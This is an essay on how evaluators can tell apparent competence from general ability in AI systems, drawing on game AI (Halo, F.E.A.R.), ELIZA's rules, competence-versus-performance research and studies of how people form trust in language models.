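# Apparent competence and general ability: what game AI design teaches evaluators of AI models

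## Looking capable and being generally capable

Apparent competence is the ability people credit to a system after watching it perform. General ability carries over to tasks the system's makers never prepared it for. The difference matters to evaluators, who test what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do, because they usually see only a model's behaviour and have to infer what produced it. Video games are a good place to study that inference because game programmers have spent decades building characters that look intelligent but run on simple rules. Several have published their rules, so anyone can compare the audience's impression with how the characters actually work.

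### What game designers aim for

A non-player character (NPC) is a game character controlled by the program, such as a shopkeeper or a guard. Game developers use "game AI" to mean the code that chooses what these characters do. In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the handbook *Game AI Pro 3*, Rabin writes that game AI is "seldom about any deep intelligence but rather about the illusion of ...". Rabin calls the intelligence that programmers can build "painfully brittle" and suggests that they might do better to work on the illusion directly.

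Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, explains why this is a sensible goal. Academic AI, in the textbook definition Dill quotes, studies agents that act to maximise their chance of success, whereas a game exists to give the player an experience. A game character therefore succeeds whenever the player responds to it as if it were real, however simple its algorithm, and fails whenever something reminds the player that it is a machine. Dill's example of both is ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s. If a character behaves reasonably, players supply reasons for its behaviour that are far more elaborate than anything in the code. Designers encourage this with barks, short spoken lines such as "Grenade!" that tell the player what a character is doing. Barks are only for the player, since the other characters get their messages through the code.

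A game designer only needs a character to look capable for as long as the game lasts, but an evaluator needs to know what produces that appearance and when it will fail.

Dill's own team saw how much more capable a program can look than it is. In their strategy game *Kohan 2*, the computer opponent cheated in two small ways. About every thirty seconds, it had a random chance of exploring a spot that the program already had on record as containing something good. It also kept a rough count of enemy strength in each area without scouting. Reviewers praised the game's AI and none of them noticed the cheats. Dill says many of the intelligent behaviours they described were side effects of the cheating.

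Observers also underrate capable characters. Dill warns against characters that "think" too hard, because a well-calculated move tends to look random or stupid when the player cannot see the reasons for it. People often change their minds, but players suspect a bug when a game character does. The makers of *Creatures*, a game well known for its AI, showed a "puzzled" icon over a creature that had changed its mind so that players would take the change as deliberate.

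### Four ways to run a guard

The simplest way to control a guard at a door in a game is with a script, in which the author specifies what happens in each situation they have thought of. If the author only thought of the player crossing the courtyard, the guard will turn, shout and draw a sword when that happens, but won't react to a player who comes over the roof.

A finite-state machine keeps a game character in one of a few listed states and moves it between them by fixed rules. In *Artificial Intelligence for Games*, a set of university lecture notes, Mount and Eastman build a guard with three states: on guard, fighting and running away. While on guard, it fights if it sees a small enemy and runs if it sees a big one. It also runs if it is losing a fight, and it returns to its post once it has escaped. The whole character fits in a table of three states by four events, with only four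 of the twelve cells filled. To a player, the guard seems to size up its opponents and know when it is beaten. But if a giant walks in while the guard is fighting a goblin, the guard carries on as before, because the table has no rule for seeing a big enemy during a fight.

A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, which the program tries in order until one succeeds. Mount and Eastman give the example of an enemy trying to enter a room, and the guard could work the same way. If the door is open, the guard walks in. Otherwise it goes up to the door and tries the knob, and if the door is locked, the guard breaks it down. The author wrote every one of these steps, though the result looks like a small piece of problem-solving.

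A planner works out the order of a character's actions, so nobody has to script it. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) defines planning as a search for a sequence of actions that satisfies a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes. If several sequences would reach the goal, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost. *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (Orkin, 2005) gives an example from the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, in which a plain attack costs 5 and every other action costs 1, so the planner prefers moving to cover and firing from there, which costs 2. The developers chose these costs because characters who take cover first look intelligent. A guard with this planner will use cover where the level has some and attack in the open where it has none, without a rule for that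 particular room, but it can use only the actions on its list.

### Shallow behaviour and general capability

Behaviour is shallow when it succeeds by relying on a script, a stored answer or a surface cue, and fails once the situation changes. The scripted guard's behaviour is shallow. Simple procedures are not always shallow. Column addition, for example, works on numbers that nobody has added before.

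A general capability carries over to tasks the system was not specifically built or trained for. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) formalizes a similar idea. It defines a model's generality as the expected value of f(t) over Q, where f(t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is the whole range of tasks it might meet, weighted by how likely each one is. The paper contrasts this with performance on a fixed list of tasks. In its thought experiment, an engineer assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter and builds a robot for those two. The robot excels at both but is hopeless at polo.

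The formula does not specify how to choose Q, and a model that had memorised the answer to every task in Q would get full marks. The definition here therefore requires tasks outside the system's preparation. Under this definition, generality is also a matter of degree. The guard with the planner is more general than the scripted guard because it can cope with a rearranged room, but neither could give a traveller directions.

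Dhar and colleagues add that an evaluator can measure all this without assuming that a hidden quantity called "intelligence" underlies the scores. Some others in the field do assume one, but both sides can agree that the useful experiment is to change the task and see whether the system still succeeds.

### Competence and performance

In linguistics, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Recorded speech is full of false starts and mid-sentence changes of plan. A linguist who treated it as direct evidence of speakers' knowledge would wrongly conclude that people hardly know their own grammar.

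In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines, drawing on two cases in which researchers removed an obstacle unrelated to the ability they were testing. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea the toys would fall. Psychologists who suspected that poor motor control was to blame showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, a test that needed no motor control. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects, so their clumsiness had been hiding something they did know. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which made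 it much safer to conclude that the ability itself was missing.

The word "knowledge" is awkward to apply to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces more of it. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without using it. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who lacks competence can do well in an exam by cheating, and a competent student can do badly because they panic.

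An observer can make two opposite mistakes. Over-attribution is crediting a system with an ability it lacks, as when an examiner passes a student who cheated. Under-attribution is dismissing an ability the system has, as when an examiner fails a student who knew the material but panicked.

Addition illustrates the first mistake. A network that had stored a giant table of sums could answer every question in the table, but Millière and Rathkopf would deny that it was competent at addition, because it couldn't add a new pair of numbers. They argue that a network that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if no human adds that way. Rating it lower because its method is unfamiliar would be under-attribution.

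Unfair tests are the more common reason evaluators underestimate a model's ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any tested on people.

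Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost exclusively in one direction, to explain away successes. That may be changing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, teaches the two errors side by side, and the systems it covers are a good reason to do so. The strongest models of late 2026 are highly capable. They reason through problems in many steps, write and run code, search the web and work with other agents, usually inside a harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. "It's all tricks" is no longer a serious general position on systems like these. The remaining question is how much a particular demonstration or score shows.

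### How much a pass is worth

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is evidence from which someone has to infer capability, not a direct measurement of it. One of the models they borrow from educational testing illustrates this inference with two parameters. The slip probability is the chance that someone who has the skill gets the question wrong, and the guess probability is the chance that someone who lacks it gets the question right, by luck or by a shortcut.

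Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a successful system is equally likely to be general or shallow. The system then attempts a demonstration that a general system would pass 95% of the time (a slip probability of 5%) and a shallow one would pass 90% of the time (a guess probability of 90%). If it passes, the evaluator's belief that it is general should rise from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The evaluator learns almost nothing from this impressive performance because a shallow system would probably have passed too.

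If the task were changed so that a shallow system would pass only 10% of the time, while a general system would still pass 95% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that the system is general from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. These figures are invented, but in general, evidence separates two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other.

| What the evaluator sees | Chance if general | Chance if shallow | Belief in generality, starting from 50% |
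|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the demonstration | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Fails the demonstration | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Passes the changed version | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Fails the changed version | 5% | 90% | 5% |

It would take 42 passes in a row on the original demonstration to provide as much evidence as a single pass on the changed version, even if each repeat were an independent trial. Jo and Wilson point out that AI models' errors are often systematic and depend on the question's wording or format. If so, a hundred near-identical questions may provide little more evidence than one.

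In games, the 90% for the shallow system is probably too low. Dill describes how programmers tune a character by repeatedly testing it and correcting the worst problems. By the time the game is on sale, even a very simple guard will respond acceptably to nearly everything an ordinary player does in front of it. Something similar happens to a language model when a test's questions and answers are in its training data. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that a correct answer can come from memory or from the ability the test is meant to measure.

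In the false-belief task, a well-known test, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a cupboard, and somebody moves it to another cupboard while he is away. The question is where Maxi will look for it, and the right answer is the cupboard where he left it. One variation makes the cupboard doors transparent. Maxi can then see where the chocolate is, so a model that merely repeats the familiar answer will get it wrong.

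A changed version of a test can also be unfair, and then the last row of the table is too harsh. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Language models did at least as well as people on these puzzles. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, the models' scores dropped. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting along the new alphabet, and that the models count badly unless they can run a short program.

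The two camps disagree, in effect, about how often a general system would pass the scrambled version. If counting errors would make a general system fail half the time, and a system without general ability would fail 90% of the time, then a failure lowers the probability that the model is general to 36%, rather than the 5% in the table. Retesting the models on the scrambled puzzles and letting them run code would help a lot in showing which figure to use.

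## ELIZA (1966): a chatbot credited with understanding

ELIZA is an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. People typed to it on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, and it replied like a psychotherapist. Some of them credited it with understanding what they told it. The case is unusually easy to check because *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program worked and prints its rules in an appendix. Weizenbaum wrote that a program's "magic crumbles away" once somebody explains it in plain enough language, and he hoped his explanation would do this to ELIZA.

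### From keyword to reply

An ELIZA script is mainly a list of keywords, and the largest list at the time had about 50. Each keyword has one or more templates, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules, for splitting a sentence into numbered parts. Each template has its own list of reassembly rules, which build a reply from those parts. For example, if a user types "It seems that you hate me", one template matches "you" followed later by "me" and labels the words between them part 3. The reassembly rule then inserts part 3 into the gap in "What makes you think I … you". It does this whatever the words are, so "It seems that you polish me" would be handled the same way.

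Weizenbaum's sample conversation includes the sentence "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program reads it from left to right. It finds no keyword before the comma, so it deletes "Well". It swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here". The only keyword in the sentence is "my". The first template for "my" requires a family word such as "mother" or "wife" somewhere after "your", and the script does not list "boyfriend" as one. The second template accepts anything after "your". The first reply on that template's list is "your" followed by the rest, so the program types YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

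ELIZA produced this reply by rule, though it looks like a therapist repeating a remark so that the client will say more. The same rules would answer "My umbrella made me come here" with YOUR UMBRELLA MADE YOU COME HERE. If the user had typed "My boyfriend made me come here, and I am frightened of him", the reply would not have changed, because the program deletes everything after a comma once it has found a keyword. It also works through each list of replies in order, to avoid repeating itself. The third reply on this list is DOES THAT SUGGEST ANYTHING ELSE WHICH BELONGS TO YOU, which treats the boyfriend as a possession.

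When a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it usually have someone specific in mind, so the program can ask who the user is thinking of. The insight is Weizenbaum's, and he wrote it into the script in advance, just as a game programmer decides that a guard should run from a giant.

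If there is no keyword, the program usually falls back on a stock remark such as PLEASE GO ON. It also has a small memory. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program makes a second reply from the sentence, using one of four patterns chosen at random, and puts it in a queue for later.

That queue produced the most impressive moment in the sample conversation. After describing a father who is afraid of everybody, the user types the single word "Bullies." The program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come there. "Bullies" was not on the program's list of keywords, so it used the oldest remark in its queue, which was about the boyfriend. A reader is likely to mistake the question for a shrewd guess that the boyfriend is a bully too.

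### Why the program played a therapist

Weizenbaum modelled the script on Rogerian therapists, who largely reflect their clients' statements back to them. He chose this setting because a therapist is one of the few people who can hold a conversation while appearing to know almost nothing about the world. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that they have never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption is the speaker's and may or may not be true.

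Almost any reply is acceptable from a therapist, so a program with no knowledge can keep a conversation going. In the terms of Jo and Wilson's model, the guess probability is very high, so even a long, fluent conversation is weak evidence of understanding. The program's lack of knowledge would be more obvious in another role. If a traveller at a ticket office asked ELIZA when the boat leaves, the keyword "when" would lead to the reply WHY DO YOU ASK, which a therapist might well say but which doesn't answer the traveller's question.

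Weizenbaum himself proposed a better check. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, not whether they can keep a conversation going. His example was a man who says he is not married and later mentions his wife. A listener who understood would infer that he was widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused. ELIZA could not do this because the only user input it kept was the remarks in its queue. Weizenbaum added that a program meant to learn from people would have to reveal its misunderstandings, whereas one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal them.

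### What the users did

Weizenbaum wrote little about users in the 1966 paper. He reported that some "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but not how many people tried it, how many thought it was human, or what he had told them beforehand. He knew this was not an experiment. He called it a striking form of Turing's test, in which a judge types to a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. He asked what design would make the test rigorous, and one of his suggestions was to make the program systematically worse and see when people stopped believing it was human. Researchers ran a controlled Turing test in 2025, with ELIZA as a baseline.

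The best-known story comes from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Another time, he suggested recording everyone's conversations so that he could read them, and people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce powerful delusions in quite normal people.

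Richard Wallace, who created the later chatbot A.L.I.C.E., seems to have merged the two incidents when retelling the story. In his version, quoted on a Seton Hill University page, the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs.

Even in its original form, the anecdote is weak evidence for delusion. It concerns one person and is known only from her employer's account. Nobody recorded how many people tried ELIZA and lost interest. More importantly, wanting privacy does not imply a belief that the program understands. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Finding out what the secretary believed would have required asking her, or seeing whether she would rely on ELIZA for something that required understanding, such as passing on a message.

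These stories gave the ELIZA effect its name, though it is unclear who coined the term. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter helped to popularise it in 1995, describing it as people's readiness to see far more understanding than is warranted in strings of symbols produced by computers. Popular usage is broader. *What Is the Eliza Effect?* (Glover, 2023) includes attributing emotions to a program, with examples such as falling in love with a chatbot or feeling insulted by one.

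By Hofstadter's definition, the ELIZA effect means seeing more understanding in a program "than is warranted," so an observer's enthusiasm isn't enough to show that it is at work. Someone also has to establish what the program can do. For ELIZA, the printed rules show this. With a frontier model, one of the most capable available, the same enthusiasm may be justified.

### Describing, behaving and believing

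Two decades before ELIZA, psychologists showed that people will describe even simple moving shapes as if they had minds. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. They asked one group of 34 only to write down what happened. According to Mishra (2024), in *Beavers, Brains & Chat Bots*, 33 of them saw a human story and one described the scene purely as geometry. Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of people, so only the first group's answers show what viewers do unprompted.

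The count is striking, but it only measures how people described what they saw. "The big triangle chased the little one" is the quickest way to report what is on the screen, and people can say it without thinking that triangles have intentions. Mishra notes that later studies got more human-like descriptions when the instructions were more open-ended, which suggests that the wording of the instructions accounts for part of the result.

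In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues studied how people behave towards computers. Under the slogan "computers are social actors", they tested whether findings about how people treat one another still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on that same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different computer or a sheet of paper, much as people speak more favourably about a teacher when the teacher is the one asking.

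In 2000, Nass and Youngme Moon called the participants' behaviour mindless, meaning that cues such as language and turn-taking trigger a social habit before anyone has considered whether it applies. They rejected the explanation that the participants thought the computer had feelings, because these were experienced computer users who denied, when asked, that they would ever treat a computer as a person. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, likewise summarise this literature as showing that people respond socially to technology while recognising that it is not human. On this account, Weizenbaum's secretary could have asked for privacy out of habit rather than delusion.

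Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents about the chatbot ChatGPT and found that about two thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it was conscious. That figure includes everyone who answered above the bottom of the scale, from people who thought the idea barely possible to people who were convinced.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked 470 US adults without AI expertise about a wider range of abilities. Participants rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). Three of the four groups first watched a short video about these models. The ratings averaged 4.68 for 13 "mind" items such as remembering and making choices, 2.63 for 12 "heart" items such as pride and embarrassment, and 1.66 for 15 "body" items such as hunger and fear.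 The labels come from earlier research and fit loosely. For example, "reasoning about things" counts as heart and "being conscious" counts as body.

These people rated language models much higher for remembering things than for getting hungry, so they did not attribute a complete human mind to them. A high rating for remembering need not be a mistake, since even ELIZA stored a few remarks and brought them up later. Ratings like these are also hard to interpret because, as *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) acknowledges, people often struggle to report accurately what they believe AI systems are.

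### From one answer to the next task

What people trust a model to do matters more in practice than whether they say it "knows things". Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this trust directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* by asking participants to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

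People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers had to look for pairs that would prompt revisions. A small language model could learn to predict when people would revise. Its predicted rate of revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a model's correct answer to a basic question about colour would have little effect on people's confidence in that model's chemistry, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change it.

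These habits can make a stronger model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. But a user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of the answers will be wrong.

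The researchers then tested eight real models. For each pair of questions, the score was b, people's predicted confidence, if the model answered correctly, and α(1 − b) if it did not. They scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. α = 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever they are more than 50% confident, and α = 99 represents a user who wants 99% confidence. At α = 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569, against 0.466 for the small model Alpaca. At α = 99, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

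Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The ranking does reverse, but the gap at the top threshold is tiny. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. The figures therefore imply that people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4 on the questions it would get wrong, and about 61% confident in Alpaca. Both percentages also rest on predictions from the small language model, not the judgements of people who had used either system. The figures do support the conclusion that people were not very good at anticipating either model's mistakes. One of the tested models correctly worked out one player's position after a series of swaps in a football team, then failed on an almost identical question about a teammate.

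Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer the explanation that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

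This assumption can also lead people to dismiss a system that works. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were not. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is no help, but it is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Confidence in Dewey fell 80% further among people who saw the stranger mistakes, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. The stranger mistakes put people off even though most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

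*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that did not find the expected effect on use. The 577 participants saw an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Bids did fall as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five. The tasks came in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the results, so the tool's pattern of errors was probably easier to learn than Dewey's.

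Expectations also carry over between different jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. People who thought the assistant was 10 points more accurate at the end of one job expected it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. They also revised their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so mistaken first impressions were slow to correct.

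Familiarity with AI may not help. He and colleagues asked people to predict GPT-4o's economic choices on a user's behalf, such as how much risk to take. The predictions were much closer to what people would choose than to what the model chose, and participants with more experience of such systems were no more accurate.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they use language models in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers match people's in one experiment, researchers may expect it to generalise to related tasks as people do. They can check this directly by testing whether the model predicts the results of new scenarios better than people can. The paper cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had done so.

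## Halo (2001): tougher enemies rated as more intelligent

Halo is a science-fiction shooter that Bungie released in 2001. The player fights an alien army, the Covenant, whose soldiers include small, cowardly Grunts and the aggressive Elites who lead them. In March 2002, two of the game's developers, Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer, gave a conference talk on how they had made these enemies seem clever. They told the audience that they had no tips for making enemies intelligent, only for making them appear so. The talk was called *The Illusion of Intelligence* (Butcher and Griesemer 2002), which is also the title of Rabin's later chapter.

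ELIZA's users left little behind but anecdotes. Halo's players filled in a survey.

### The playtests

A Halo fan site published the speakers' notes under the heading *They're Random, Baby!* According to the notes, Bungie brought in 25 to 35 people for each playtest, none of whom were hardcore players or had played the game before. They played for an hour in a lab while the designers watched, then answered questions about the experience. The speakers compared the answers from two playtests, one with weak enemies and one with tough ones.

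| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Enemies very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Enemies somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Enemies not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

Butcher and Griesemer's slides do not list what Bungie changed between the two versions, but the word "Lifespan" beside the results suggests that the tough enemies took longer to kill. In *7 Ways to Make Your AI Smarter*, Hale (2009), a games blogger who had worked on another action game, writes that the biggest difference between the finished game's easiest and hardest settings is that enemies have more health on the hardest. They also shoot more accurately and do more damage. If the playtest versions differed in the same way, five times as many players called the tough enemies very intelligent even though the same code chose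 the enemies' actions in both versions.

Hale's explanation is that enemies with more health live long enough to show what they can do. Halo's enemies could take cover, throw grenades, climb into vehicles and inspect dead bodies, but a player who kills one in two seconds sees none of that. On this account, the players who fought weak enemies were the ones who misjudged, because they underrated characters whose abilities they had not had time to see.

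The notes suggest a different explanation, which is that players assume easy enemies are stupid. If the reverse is also true, some players took losing a fight as a sign of a clever opponent, and the group with tough enemies overrated their intelligence. Players who enjoyed themselves more may also have rated everything higher. Nearly all the players with tough enemies thought the difficulty was about right, compared with barely half of the others.

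The survey cannot separate these explanations because lifespan, danger and enjoyment probably all changed together. Bungie could have separated the first two by giving one group of players enemies with extra health but weak weapons, and another group enemies with ordinary health but deadly weapons. If only the first group rated the enemies as more intelligent, the cause would be the enemies' longer lifespan.

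The groups were probably small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap in ratings. The percentages for the weak version fit a group of 25 people, 2 of whom chose "very intelligent". Apart from one rounding slip, those for the tough version fit a group of 28, of whom 12 did. If those numbers are right, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 comparisons, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 56 percentage points. A more serious worry is that the game may have improved in other ways between the two sessions, since Bungie used its playtests to decide what to fix. Butcher and Griesemer did not report how much else had improved, or whether the two groups played the same levels.

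Sturtevant's lecture slides *Video Game AI* reproduce the table under the line "Stronger enemies perceived as smarter". That is a fair summary if "stronger" means harder to kill, but it does not follow that players notice better decision-making. In a study by Wetzel and Anderson (2017), *What You See Is Not What You Get*, people played a turn-based strategy game against two dozen computer opponents and ranked them. The opponents that used complex techniques often scored higher, but players did not find them more difficult, realistic or fun than much simpler ones. The opponent that players considered most realistic chose its moves with a method based on random sampling, and was arguably the least human-like.

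### Making the enemies' reasons visible

Halo's Grunts run away when an Elite dies. At first no playtester noticed, so the designers kept adding clues. In the released game, every Grunt fled every time an Elite died, screaming and waving its hands above its head, and about half the time one of them shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The speaker still estimated that fewer than a third of players made the connection. That figure is a designer's guess, not a survey result, but the early playtests also showed that players could miss a real rule linking a leader's death to the troops' morale, even though they had to watch the enemies closely to survive.

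Damian Isla, who was responsible for the AI in the next two Halo games, blamed the pace of the fighting. In an interview reported by Game Developer, he said that so much is going on in a gun battle that "subtlety flies straight over the player's head". Grunts also positioned themselves in front of the more valuable Elites, which showed the same hierarchy less obviously, but Isla thought that nothing else came across as clearly as the screaming.

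The same reasoning led Bungie to remove anything that influenced an enemy's behaviour but that players couldn't see. Butcher and Griesemer said that a character seems much less smart when players don't understand why it made a decision. They discarded a "fuzzy" emotion system in favour of simple rules of cause and effect, and they showed each character's state through speech, posture and gesture, so that a hiding enemy looked like it was hiding. Enemies also turn to look at newcomers, watch their friends walk past and spin round when someone shoots at them. These behaviours were easy to program, and the speakers considered them very lifelike.

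A simpler character can look more intelligent because, as Dill warns, well-calculated moves can look random. For this reason, Butcher and Griesemer gave each species one dominant trait. A Grunt is a coward, so when it hides from a player who is aiming at it, the player knows why.

Players filled in some of the reasons themselves. Butcher and Griesemer described them as "naively confident in your AI programmer". If enemies are standing near a power switch, players assume, until shown otherwise, that the enemies know they are supposed to protect it. Bungie "mostly faked" these strategic goals, and the designers mainly had to avoid doing anything that would reveal this.

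Early versions of Halo had a short pause between an enemy seeing the player and recognising them as a threat, so that players could attack first or back away. A person would also need a moment to react, but playtesters took the pause for a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. In *Teaming Up with Halo's AI*, a post on a fan site, Wu (2007) observed that Bungie restored the pause for one kind of sniper in Halo 3, and that this made one of the most frustrating parts of Halo 2 much more enjoyable. This is only a fan's opinion, but it concerns how the pause felt to play against, whereas the playtesters were judging how it looked. These judgements can differ, and a survey about intelligence measures only the second.

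The appearance of intelligence was partly accurate. Each Halo enemy has its own limited knowledge, gathered through simulated senses, and that knowledge can be wrong. If the player slips away unseen, the enemy's record still places the player where it last saw them. In a 2008 lecture reported in *In-Depth* (Kumar, 2008), Isla called this the most interesting kind of good mistake, because it lets the player surprise the enemy. Walking into a wall would be a bad mistake. A player who says "it thinks I'm still behind that rock" is describing fairly accurately what the program has stored.

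### Building the arena to suit the AI

Bungie also chose where the fights took place. Butcher and Griesemer explained that a battle in a corridor involves little strategy, so the enemies have nothing intelligent to do. In a space with several connected routes, enemies can flank the player, which makes them seem cleverer. The player can also flank them and watch them react. Too many routes led to chaos, so the designers usually kept the fight in one place by adding an open area between two positions with good cover.

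Each group of enemies had a large territory to hold and a condition for giving it up, such as losing a certain number of soldiers. When the condition was met, the survivors fell back to a more easily defended place that a designer had picked in advance. This behaviour came from a finite-state machine with two states, attacking and defending, but to a player it looked like a commander realising that the position was lost. The system could handle much more complicated plans, but the speakers estimated that about 80% of encounters needed only this.

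The distance at which players fought also affected how intelligent the enemies seemed. Enemies seemed oblivious to danger when a player sniped from far away, and moved awkwardly, like robots, when a player fought too much at arm's length. According to the notes, "Nothing breaks our AI faster than engaging it from the wrong range." Bungie adjusted the range of the weapons and the distance at which enemies became active, rather than teaching the enemies to deal with snipers, so that players would mostly stay where the AI looked its best.

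This is good game design, and Bungie was open about it. It also means that an hour of ordinary play is poor evidence of how the enemies would cope elsewhere. To test how general the enemies' tactics were, an evaluator would start with the situations Bungie avoided, by putting an Elite in a corridor or shooting at it from a distant hill.

Much the same applies when developers demonstrate their own AI system. They know which tasks suit it and may steer towards them without meaning to deceive. An outsider learns more by choosing the tasks, especially if the developers can first say where they expect the system to fail. Butcher and Griesemer's list of bad distances is the kind of information an evaluator should ask for.

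### Two experiments with Ubisoft characters

Bungie's comparison changed too many things at once. Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Breaking players' expectations*. They gave soldiers and civilians from the military shooter *Ghost Recon Breakpoint* one of two simple behaviours, either surrendering or running at the player's character while shooting.

In the first experiment, 102 volunteers (91 of them men) from a research panel run by the game's publisher, Ubisoft, watched four silent videos, one for each combination of appearance and behaviour. After each video they rated the character on five items meant to measure perceived intelligence: competent, knowledgeable, intelligent, sensible and responsible. They also rated its believability, with items such as how predictable it was.

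Players of such games expect soldiers to attack and civilians to surrender. The volunteers rated characters who did this as more intelligent than soldiers who surrendered and civilians who attacked. Poivet and colleagues measured the size of the effect with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that goes with a given factor. Whether the behaviour matched the character's appearance accounted for 24% of the variation in ratings for "predictable" and 11% for "sensible", but only 3% for "intelligent".

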